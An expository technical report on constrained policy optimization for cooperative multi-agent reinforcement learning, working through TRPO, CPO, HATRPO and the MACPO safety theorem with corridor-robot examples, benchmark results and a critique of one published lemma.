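# Constrained policy optimization for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: its guarantees and their assumptions

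## The problem: a team that must earn reward within cost limits

Constrained policy optimization for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training several agents to earn a shared reward while keeping certain expected costs under fixed limits. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a robot, a car, or the controller of one leg of a walking machine. The costs represent events the designer wants to be rare, such as collisions. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such methods, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, along with a safety theorem for the idealized procedure they are based on.

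In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities to increase the total reward.

### Two robots and a corridor

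As an example, two warehouse robots, A and B, carry goods through a corridor only one robot wide. Real warehouses often have such corridors. *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) describes space-saving warehouses with these narrow aisles and few places to wait without blocking others. On the warehouse floor in *Late Autumn* (2026), 470 of the 691 free cells lie in one-wide corridors, where a robot that stops to work blocks all the robots behind it. In the example, the state consists of both robots' positions, headings and loads. Each robot can drive on, wait or back up, and the team earns a reward of 1 for every delivery.

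Early deliveries should count for more than late ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, takes care of this by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a delivery five steps ahead counts as 0.59. The quantity to maximize is the expected discounted total:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the starting state, the policy and the surroundings.

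Three further quantities come from this one, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give their standard definitions. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

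Suppose robot A is at the entrance to the empty corridor. Driving in leads to an average total reward of 8, waiting leads to 6, and the current policy does each half the time. The value of the state is then 7, so driving in has an advantage of +1 and waiting has an advantage of −1. Advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always average to zero, so an action with a positive advantage is worth taking more often. The cost advantage is calculated the same way from costs, and a positive one means that the action leads to a higher average total cost than the policy does in that state.

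### The constrained Markov game

For a single agent, the standard way to add safety limits is the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use it to look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within their limits. Gu and colleagues extend the same idea to a team. Their constrained Markov game has n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. It has one reward function R(s, a), which depends on the state and on the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). Each agent i also has one or more cost functions Cⁱⱼ(s, aⁱ), each with its own threshold cⁱⱼ. The team must maximize J(π) subject to

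Jⁱⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱⱼ(sₜ, aⁱₜ) ] ≤ cⁱⱼ for every agent i and every cost j.

A joint policy that meets all of these inequalities is feasible. The benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) uses the same definition.

The reward depends on every agent's action, while each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. In the corridor, suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it drives forward into an occupied cell. If A stops halfway down the corridor, A incurs no cost, and B's cost for that step does not change. At the next step, however, B may be behind an occupied cell, where driving forward incurs a cost of 1. A therefore affects B's costs through the next state. Gu and colleagues argue that this cost structure is realistic, using the example of a car that runs a red light: it may not put any other car at immediate risk of hitting a pedestrian, but the traffic it disrupts can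 cause hazards soon afterwards.

That defence fails when the two robots drive into the same empty cell between them. Neither was driving into an occupied cell, so neither incurs a cost, yet they collide. The collision can instead be given a cost one step later, for being in a state where the robots touch. This cost depends only on the state, so it fits the definition. The benchmark tasks of Gu and colleagues come close to this. In one of them, several agents each control part of a single walking robot, and an agent incurs a cost of 1 if the robot's next position is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or if the robot topples over. That next position depends on all the agents' movements. Basing the cost on the next state instead of the present one changes the discounted sum only by a factor of 1/γ and a fixed term for the starting state, and adjusting the threshold can account for both.

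*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) and *SafeDiSTL* (2026) replace the separate costs with one shared cost, which depends on the joint action, and one budget for the team. Aydeniz and colleagues argued in 2025 that constraints should apply to joint behaviour, since safety in a cooperative task is usually a property of the team rather than of each member. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) summarizes their argument. With a shared budget of 10, robot A could use all 10 by itself, which separate thresholds of 5 would forbid.

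The definition also restricts how the agents may randomize. Each draws its action independently once the state is given, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a | s) = π¹(a¹ | s) × … × πⁿ(aⁿ | s)

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a product policy and contrast it with joint policies in general, which may correlate the agents' choices. Suppose both robots wait at opposite ends of the corridor. A fair rule would toss one coin to decide which robot enters, but no product policy can do that. If each robot enters with probability one half, both enter a quarter of the time and neither enters another quarter. A product policy can rule out a double entry only if one robot never enters from that state. A traffic light that both robots could see would solve the problem, because it would be part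 of the state, but it would have to be installed.

### What a satisfied constraint permits

A constraint is satisfied when the discounted sum of costs, averaged over all the ways an episode might go, is at or below a set limit. This does not limit the cost of any single episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example, without discounting, in which the budget is 25. A policy runs for 100 episodes, with a cost of zero in 90 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

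Their measurements show the same pattern in trained policies. They tested five standard single-agent algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 method that MACPO builds on, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25 but exceeded the limit on mean cost. Averages over three training runs are thin evidence for ranking the algorithms, but they are enough to show that a policy can keep its mean cost under the limit and still far exceed it in its worst episodes.

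Discounting also leaves room for violations, because costs late in an episode count for little. With γ = 0.99, a robot that drives safely for 500 steps and then hits something on each of the next 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.65, less than the cost of 1 for a single collision at the first step. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the implementations they tested train their value functions on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. A reported cost curve may therefore measure a different quantity from the one a theorem bounds.

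There is no reason to expect a reward-seeking learner to leave its cost allowance unused. In an experiment similar to the corridor example, from *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), two agents cross a grid of 16 cells and incur a cost of 1 each time they meet on the same cell, except at the start and the target. They begin with a policy that has zero cost and end with one whose cost is close to the limit. If a robot's shortest route crosses the other robot's path, a limit of 0.05 allows it to risk that route occasionally.

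This is not a problem when costs are small and repeatable, like gearbox wear or energy use, but it matters when one violation is a disaster. A threshold of zero forbids all violations if costs are never negative, but most published limits are above zero. State-wise constraints are stricter in a different way because they apply at every step. Under the version in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), low costs at one step cannot make up for excess at another.

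### Who trains the agents, and for whose reward

Although the robots must act separately, they can learn together. In centralized training with decentralized execution, a trainer uses information from all the agents while they learn, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to research on planning, and before that to work from the 1950s on team decisions, which involved finding a solution for the whole team and then giving each member a part. Training can use any information that the agents will lack later, including each other's policies and a joint estimate of value. Because this allows so many methods, the term is loose, and Amato knows of no formal definition. A common arrangement has a central critic, a neural network that estimates value from all the agents' information,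 and a separate policy network for each agent. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is no longer used once training ends.

In MACPO, a method in this family, agents update their policies one at a time in a random order, and each agent accounts for the earlier updates. A coordinator must announce the order and pass along the new policies.

Independent learners have no such help. Each one updates from its own experience and treats the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing as the others learn. For example, robot B may learn that the corridor is usually free because A tends to wait, while A is learning to wait less. B's estimates are then out of date. Amato explains that this nonstationarity can prevent independent value-learning methods from converging, though they often perform well in practice. Even with perfect estimates, the robots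 could fail to coordinate. If "A goes first" and "B goes first" are equally good plans, each robot on its own finds going and waiting equally attractive, and nothing makes them pick the same plan. Letting one agent learn while the others keep their policies fixed would remove the nonstationarity, but the agents would need to agree on whose turn it is.

The reward can be shared or individual regardless of who does the training. When both robots earn 1 for any delivery, A loses nothing by giving way to a loaded B. If each robot earns only from its own deliveries, giving way delays A and earns it nothing. There is also no single J(π) that could rise at every step, because a change that raises A's return may lower B's. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies this second kind of game, with a reward function for each agent and one cost common to all. Identical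 rewards are a special case of that setting, whereas Gu and colleagues include them in the definition of their problem.

### Measuring a change of policy, and putting a price on cost

The guarantees in this field depend on changing a policy by small amounts, so they need a measure of how far a new policy is from the old one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

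D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of their ratio:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

If robot A used to enter the corridor with probability 0.5 and now does so with probability 0.6, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.020. If the probability rises only to 0.55, total variation halves to 0.05, while KL divergence falls to about 0.005, a quarter of its earlier value. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of total variation. Achiam and colleagues use a general inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2), to turn a limit on KL divergence into a limit on total variation.

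A trust region is the set of policies within a chosen distance δ of the current policy πₖ:

{ π : average over states of D_KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ }

The data on the two robots come from the old policy, so they describe the states it visits. If A rarely entered the corridor while B was inside, the data contain almost nothing about how a face-to-face standoff ends. An estimate of the new policy's reward or cost from these data, called a surrogate, is therefore reliable only while the new policy leads to roughly the same situations.

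The last tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0 that turns a limit into a penalty. With one cost J_C and threshold d, the problem becomes

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Suppose the threshold is 5. A hasty policy earns 10 at a cost of 8, and a careful one earns 8 at a cost of 5. With λ = 0.5, the hasty policy scores 8.5 and the careful one 8. With λ = 1, the hasty policy's score drops to 7 and the careful one's stays at 8. Gu and colleagues explain why the formula reproduces the original problem. For any policy over the limit, raising λ without end drives the score to minus infinity. For any policy within the limit, the score is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. Training cannot use an infinite penalty, so it raises λ while the measured cost is too high and lowers it afterwards. Tetteh and Fleming caution that with neural networks this procedure does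 not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses this procedure, whereas MACPO builds the limits into each update as constraints.

Gu and colleagues proved that if a team follows their idealized procedure, its expected reward never falls from one iteration to the next and its expected costs never exceed their thresholds. This report examines the guarantee's assumptions about the agents, their rewards and the way they take turns, and whether costs still stay within their thresholds in practice, when neural networks learn from a finite number of episodes.

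## Improvement guarantees for one learner, then for a team (2015 to 2021)

The 2021 safety theorem builds on single-agent bounds on how much reward or cost can change when a policy changes slightly. These bounds are not enough when several agents change their policies at once, so the theorem also uses an identity for teams.

### Judging a new policy with old data

Suppose an agent has data from its current policy π and is considering a new policy π′. An exact formula links their returns:

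J(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and ρ′(s) is the expected number of visits that the new policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted. The formula follows from summing the advantages over an episode of the new policy. On average, the advantage of an action equals the immediate reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. Adding up these terms with their discounts cancels every value except that of the starting state, which leaves the episode's total discounted reward minus the old policy's expected total from the same start.

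The agent cannot compute ρ′ from its data, which show only how often the old policy visits each state, ρ(s). Schulman and colleagues use ρ instead, which gives the surrogate:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

At π′ = π, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that raises one therefore raises the other, but this does not tell the agent how small the step has to be. Sham Kakade and John Langford had answered that question in 2002 for new policies that are mixtures of the old policy and another one. Schulman and colleagues extended the answer to all stochastic policies in their method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO):

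J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · maxₛ D_KL(π ‖ π′), where C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²

The KL divergence is the largest in any state, and max|A| is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

The proof runs the old and new policies on the same random numbers. If the total variation distance between them is at most α in every state, one can match the random draws so that the policies choose different actions with probability at most α at each step. Both runs visit the same states until the policies first disagree, so the surrogate correctly counts the advantage of the first differing action. Errors can come only from later disagreements, in states reached after the runs have separated. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, so it shrinks with α².

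The constant comes from the same argument. By step t, the runs have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and the error at that step is at most 4α max|A| times this probability. Discounting and summing over all steps bounds the total error by 4γα² max|A| / (1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the length of the future and the other from the growing chance that the runs have separated. Since α² is at most the KL divergence, the bound above follows.

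This bound implies monotonic improvement. Let M(π′) be its right-hand side. For the old policy π, the KL divergence is zero, so M(π) = J(π). If π′ maximizes M, then M(π′) ≥ M(π), and the bound gives J(π′) ≥ M(π′), so J(π′) ≥ J(π). The agent's return therefore never falls if it repeats this step.

The guarantee is expensive, however. With γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, the constant is

C = 4 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² = 39,600.

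In the corridor example, entering had an advantage of +1, waiting had an advantage of −1, and robot A did each half the time. If every state offers a choice like this, raising the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.5 + x adds 2x to the surrogate at each step, or 200x over the discounted future. The penalty is about 39,600 × 2x². The surrogate gain minus the penalty is greatest when x is about 0.0013, so the robot should raise the probability only to 0.5013, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.13, even though the better action is obvious in every state.

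Schulman and colleagues write that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm instead maximizes the surrogate within a trust region that limits the average KL divergence over states to δ. They used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 in all their experiments. With C = 39,600, a maximum KL divergence of 0.01 would give a penalty of 396, while the surrogate could rise by at most about 14. The theorem therefore does not rule out a large fall in return for steps of this size.

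The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples. TRPO still learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty failed to make them hop or walk forward. A line search shortens any step that fails to raise the surrogate or leaves the trust region. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

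Researchers still build on the bound, and some now do so to train language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also replaces the maximum KL divergence with an average over a batch of data to make the computation feasible.

### Adding a cost limit

Costs have the same mathematical form as rewards, so a similar bound can limit how much they rise. It helps if the bound depends on the average change in policy, since that is what TRPO controls. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound of this kind for reward. In Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues gave bounds for both reward and cost. For a cost C, the bound is

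J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) + 2γε_C/(1 − γ) · D_TV(π′, π) ]

E is the average over states visited by the old policy and actions chosen by the new one. A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, and ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The term with A_C is the cost surrogate, which the agent can estimate using data from the old policy. The other term accounts for the new policy visiting different states.

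An agent that keeps the whole right-hand side at or below its limit d cannot break the limit. If its current policy is feasible, there is always at least one allowed choice, which is to change nothing. However, when γ is close to 1, this rule also leads to tiny steps. CPO therefore leaves out the second term and relies on a trust region. At each iteration, it looks for the policy with the highest reward surrogate for which

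J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d and the average KL divergence is at most δ.

Achiam and colleagues proved how far this update can overshoot the limit in the worst case:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible overshoot is about 1,400 × ε_C. If each step costs either 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is useless once ε_C exceeds roughly 0.07. Even at ε_C = 0.01, it allows an overshoot of about 14. A matching bound for reward allows a decrease of the same form. This version of CPO therefore limits how far a single update can reduce reward or exceed the cost limit, but it guarantees neither improvement nor feasibility.

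### How CPO takes a step

A neural network can have thousands of parameters or more, so CPO simplifies the problem again. It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the change in parameters, x, and KL divergence as a quadratic function. The update becomes

maximize gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and c is the current expected cost minus the limit. When a solution exists and both constraints bind, it has the form x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. The multiplier ν sets how much the step turns away from rising cost, and λ sets its length. CPO needs to solve only for these multipliers, which is much easier than searching over all the parameters.

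For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.02, so a step can have a length of at most 0.2. The reward gradient is g = (1, 1) and the cost gradient is b = (1, 0), so reward rises equally with both parameters and cost rises only with the first. With no cost limit, the best step would be about (0.14, 0.14). If the policy is exactly at its cost limit, CPO takes the step (0, 0.2) instead. If the cost is 0.1 too high, the step is about (−0.1, 0.17), which brings the cost back to the limit and still gains some reward.

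If the cost is 0.3 too high, no step of length 0.2 can bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and uses a recovery step, which lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

In the example, the recovery step is (−0.2, 0), which also lowers the reward by 0.2. MACPO later gives each agent a similar recovery step. After either kind of step, a line search checks the surrogate constraints again, because the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations.

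CPO computes new multipliers at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method gradually adjusts its multiplier from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought costs close to the limit and kept them there. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit, but its costs rose too high or fell too low along the way. For one four-legged robot, cost jumped when it learned to run, after about 350 iterations, because the method's multiplier rose too slowly.

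In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues helped CPO meet its limit by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. They plotted this stricter cost in their main comparison, which was fair because the Lagrangian method used the same cost. In a separate test without the estimate, CPO still came close to meeting its limit.

### The record in Safety Gym

CPO did much worse on a larger set of tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, with 18 constrained tasks for three simulated robots: a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. They had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. Each step with an unsafe event incurred a cost of 1, episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit on the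 average undiscounted cost per episode was 25.

The comparison included PPO (proximal policy optimization), a simpler relative of TRPO that limits policy changes by clipping probability ratios. The results below are scaled relative to PPO trained without a cost limit. An excess cost of 1 means exceeding the limit by as much as PPO did, and 0 means meeting it.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 tasks | Excess cost, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo tasks | Excess cost, Doggo tasks |
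|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

By the end of training, CPO had removed only about two fifths of PPO's excess cost. The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit but lost most of the reward. They earned almost no reward on the Doggo tasks, so their low costs there are weak evidence of whether a robot can learn to walk both safely and usefully. On the point robot, which is a better test, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return with an excess cost of 0.014, while CPO matched PPO's return with an excess cost of 0.353.

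Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's excess cost to its approximation errors and say that their result contradicts the 2017 finding. Their explanation is that the Safety Gym tasks are harder. Their decision to leave out the learned danger estimate may also have hurt CPO, but CPO had still done well without it in the 2017 test. They used only three training runs per task and tuned the algorithms by hand, so small differences between the methods mean little. The gap in excess cost between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too wide to dismiss on those grounds, so by 2019 CPO had the worse safety record despite its stronger theory.

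### When two good updates make a bad one

Learning in a team raises a problem that no single-agent bound covers. Suppose two robots wait at opposite ends of the corridor and play a one-step game. If neither moves, the team earns 0. If exactly one moves, the team earns +1. If both move, they block each other and the team earns −2.

Under the current policy, neither robot moves. Robots A and B each calculate that moving would earn the team +1 if the other stayed put. If both update at once, both move and the team earns −2. If A updates first, it moves and the team's return rises to +1. B then stays, because moving would lower the return to −2.

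Smaller steps avoid the crash but do not solve the coordination problem. If both robots move with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 4p². Starting from p = 0, equal simultaneous steps raise the reward until p reaches one quarter, where the reward is only 0.25. Beyond that point, either robot would lower the reward by moving more often, so both reduce their probabilities. Updating the robots in turn can break this symmetry, because once one robot's probability passes one quarter, the other does better by moving less, and the first then does better by moving more.

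*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses another small game to show that trust regions do not prevent such failures either. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. Their means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. A KL limit of 0.5 lets each agent shift its mean by up to 1. If both update at once, agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because agent 2's mean is positive, while agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because agent 1's mean is negative. The expected reward falls to −0.5625, nine times as bad as before. If agent 2 instead waits for agent 1's update, agent 1's mean is already positive, so agent 2 raises its own to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

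### Splitting the joint advantage

Turning this idea into a theorem requires a measure of how much each agent contributes to a joint action. For agents numbered 1 to n in any order, Q¹ᐧᐧᵐ(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the expected return from state s when the first m agents take the given actions, the others draw theirs from their current policies, and everyone follows the current policies afterwards. This equals the state value V(s) when m = 0 and the joint action value Q(s, a) when m = n.

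Agent m's advantage, given the actions of the agents before it, is the difference that its own action makes:

Aᵐ(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) = Q¹ᐧᐧᵐ(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) − Q¹ᐧᐧᵐ⁻¹(s, a¹, …, aᵐ⁻¹)

The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma states that these differences add up to the joint advantage:

A(s, a) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

For the proof, write each advantage as its difference of Q-values:

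(Q¹ − V) + (Q¹ᐧᐧ² − Q¹) + … + (Q − Q¹ᐧᐧⁿ⁻¹)

In this telescoping sum, every Q-value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving Q − V, the joint advantage.

In the corridor game, starting from "nobody moves", A's move has an advantage of +1. Given that A moves, B's move has an advantage of −2 − 1 = −3. The total is −2, which is the joint advantage of both moving. Simultaneous updates instead use an advantage of +1 for each robot, which gives an incorrect total of +2.

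The decomposition lemma holds for a joint value function of any form. Some multi-agent methods assume that this function splits into separate values for each agent, for example as a sum. No such sum fits the corridor game. The values of the two outcomes where one robot moves add up to 2, while those of "nobody moves" and "both move" add up to −2, and in a sum of separate values these totals would be equal. The lemma still applies because B's contribution may depend on what A does.

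### From the lemma to a team guarantee

Kuba and colleagues combine the lemma with the TRPO bound. They treat the team as one large agent whose action is the joint action, so the bound applies with the joint advantage A(s, a). For a product policy, the KL divergence in any state is the sum of the agents' separate KL divergences. The largest total in any one state cannot exceed the sum of each agent's own maximum. Together with the lemma, this gives

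J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Σₘ [ Lᵐ − C · maxₛ D_KL(πᵐ ‖ π′ᵐ) ]

Here Lᵐ is the discounted sum of agent m's advantages. States come from the old joint policy, earlier agents' actions from their new policies, and agent m's action from its candidate policy. C is the TRPO constant, except that max|A| is taken over joint actions.

The agents then update one after another, each maximizing its own bracket. If an agent keeps its old policy, its KL divergence is zero. Its Lᵐ is also zero, because its advantages average to zero under its old policy, whatever the earlier agents have changed. Its bracket is then zero, so the maximum is at least zero. The sum of the maximized brackets is therefore never negative, and the team's return never falls.

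The corridor game lasts one step, so actions cannot affect later states. The penalty is therefore zero, and each robot can safely take a full greedy step on its turn. In longer games, the penalty applies again, with the same large constant as before.

The guarantee holds even if the order of updates changes at every iteration. Kuba and colleagues draw the order at random. If every order keeps a fixed positive probability of being drawn, and every policy gives each action at least some small probability, each limit point of the procedure is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's return by changing its policy alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. In the corridor game, both robots moving with probability one quarter is also a Nash equilibrium, and it earns 0.25 instead of 1.

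### HATRPO and HAPPO

Kuba and colleagues developed two practical algorithms from this procedure, HATRPO and HAPPO, which are heterogeneous-agent versions of TRPO and PPO. "Heterogeneous" means the agents can have different actions and separate policy networks. In HATRPO, each agent replaces its penalty with a limit δ on its average KL divergence, as TRPO does, and finds its step with the same linear and quadratic approximations.

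The algorithms also reweight the old data to account for earlier agents' updates, so they don't need to collect new data after every turn. Suppose robot A used to enter the corridor with probability 0.5 and now enters with probability 0.6. When robot B updates, it multiplies the joint advantage by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in samples where A entered and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in samples where A waited. With more agents, each one multiplies the joint advantage by the ratios for all the agents that updated before it. The whole team can therefore use one estimator of the joint advantage.

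HAPPO uses the same weights but replaces the KL limit with PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding an agent for pushing the ratio between its new and old action probabilities beyond a set range. This avoids second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, but it moves the algorithm further from the procedure the theorem covers. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Nasiri and Rezghi, 2023) points out that clipping does not keep PPO inside a trust region or guarantee monotonic improvement.

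Many earlier team methods made all agents share one policy network. Kuba and colleagues show how much reward this can lose in a game with an even number of agents, n, where each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 only if the first half chooses 0 and the second half 1, or the other way round. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1, but if all agents must use the same probabilities, the best expected reward is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. This is an extreme case, because the shared policy has no input that distinguishes the agents. A shared network that also received each agent's number could solve the game.

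Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and HAPPO on three battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents. In StarCraft II, both algorithms and MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, reached a 100% win rate, so the scenarios did not show which was best. On the robot tasks, HATRPO and HAPPO earned higher rewards than MAPPO and the other baselines, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost all of these tasks, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to HATRPO's stricter KL limit. Nasiri and Rezghi later reported better results than both with an algorithm that keeps the sequential updates but uses a KL penalty. These experiments support sequential updates as a practical method, but they do not test the theorem, since none of the algorithms computes the exact update that the proof requires.

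### What the reward proof needs

Most importantly, the proof assumes a shared reward. The brackets add up to the change in one return, so an improvement by any agent helps the whole team. With separate rewards, each robot's return would have its own sum, and an update that makes B's bracket positive in one sum could make it negative in the other.

The proof also assumes exact values for the joint advantage of every joint action in every state. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions per state, so a large team has to rely on estimates, and the theorem does not cover errors in those estimates. The theorem assumes that each agent's policy depends on the full state, although a real robot may see only part of the corridor.

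Finally, the agents must know whose turn it is and what the agents before them have changed. In the corridor game, robot B needs A's new policy to calculate that moving has an advantage of −3. With A's old policy, B would calculate +1 and drive into the corridor. Gu and colleagues keep these turns in MACPO and add a bound on each agent's costs.

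## The 2021 safety theorem and its proof

Gu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.4 their guarantee that expected reward never falls and expected costs never exceed their thresholds. The claim about cost depends on a new bound, Lemma 4.3, which is false as published because it omits the direct effect of one agent's new policy on another agent's cost. A corrected bound restores the theorem, but each agent must then account for every agent's costs.

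### A bound for each agent's cost

To keep the formulas short, suppose that each agent has one cost, and number the agents in the order of their turns. Agent i's own cost advantage, A_Cⁱ(s, aⁱ), is the difference that its action makes to its own expected cost while all the other agents act on their current policies. The cost surrogate L_Cⁱ(π′ⁱ) is the discounted sum of these advantages when the states come from the old joint policy and agent i's actions come from its candidate policy π′ⁱ. Let Dᵐ be the distance that agent m moves, measured as the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. Lemma 4.3 is then

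Jⁱ(π′) ≤ Jⁱ(π) + L_Cⁱ(π′ⁱ) + νⁱ (D¹ + … + Dⁿ), where νⁱ = 4γ max|A_Cⁱ(s, aⁱ)| / (1 − γ)²

This resembles the TRPO bound with the signs reversed, because a cost needs an upper bound and a reward needs a lower one. The other agents enter only through how far their policies move. Gu and colleagues stress that the surrogate does not depend on the other agents' new policies, so if all the changes are small, each agent can consider only its own reward and cost surrogates.

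### Algorithm 1, line by line

The procedure starts from an initial joint policy (line 1) and then repeats the following steps (line 2). In line 3, the trainer computes the reward advantage of every joint action in every state, and each agent's own cost advantages for each of its actions in every state. In line 4, the trainer uses the largest of these values to compute the constants C for the reward and νⁱ for each cost. In line 5, the trainer draws a random order, in which the agents then take turns (line 6).

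On its turn, agent m maximizes the reward surrogate minus the KL penalty, Lᵐ − C·Dᵐ, just as in the procedure without costs. What is new is that it must choose from a restricted set of policies (line 8). A policy belongs to the set if

Jᵐ(π) + L_Cᵐ(π′ᵐ) + νᵐ (D¹ + … + Dᵐ) ≤ cᵐ and Dᵐ ≤ δᵐ

The inequality with the threshold cᵐ applies Lemma 4.3 to agent m's own cost, counting every move made so far in the iteration. The radius δᵐ protects the other agents. Agent m computes it in line 7, using a formula from Remark B.1 in the paper's appendix:

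δᵐ = the smallest value, over all other agents i, of [ cⁱ − Jⁱ(π) − L_Cⁱ(π′ⁱ) − νⁱ (D¹ + … + Dᵐ⁻¹) ] / νⁱ

L_Cⁱ is zero for agents that have not yet had their turn. The expression in square brackets is agent i's slack, the gap between its threshold and its bound so far. Dividing the slack by νⁱ gives the distance agent m can move before agent i's bound reaches its threshold.

Suppose robots A and B both have a threshold of 5 and a cost constant of 100. A's expected cost is 4, B's is 4.5, and A goes first. B has a slack of 0.5, so A's radius is 0.5/100 = 0.005. A picks a policy at a distance of 0.002, which gives a penalty of 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. Its cost surrogate is 0.3, so A's own bound is 4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 4.5. That leaves A with a slack of 0.5, so B's radius is also 0.005. A's move also raised B's bound by 0.2, from 4.5 to 4.7, so B's own surrogate and penalty may add at most 0.3.

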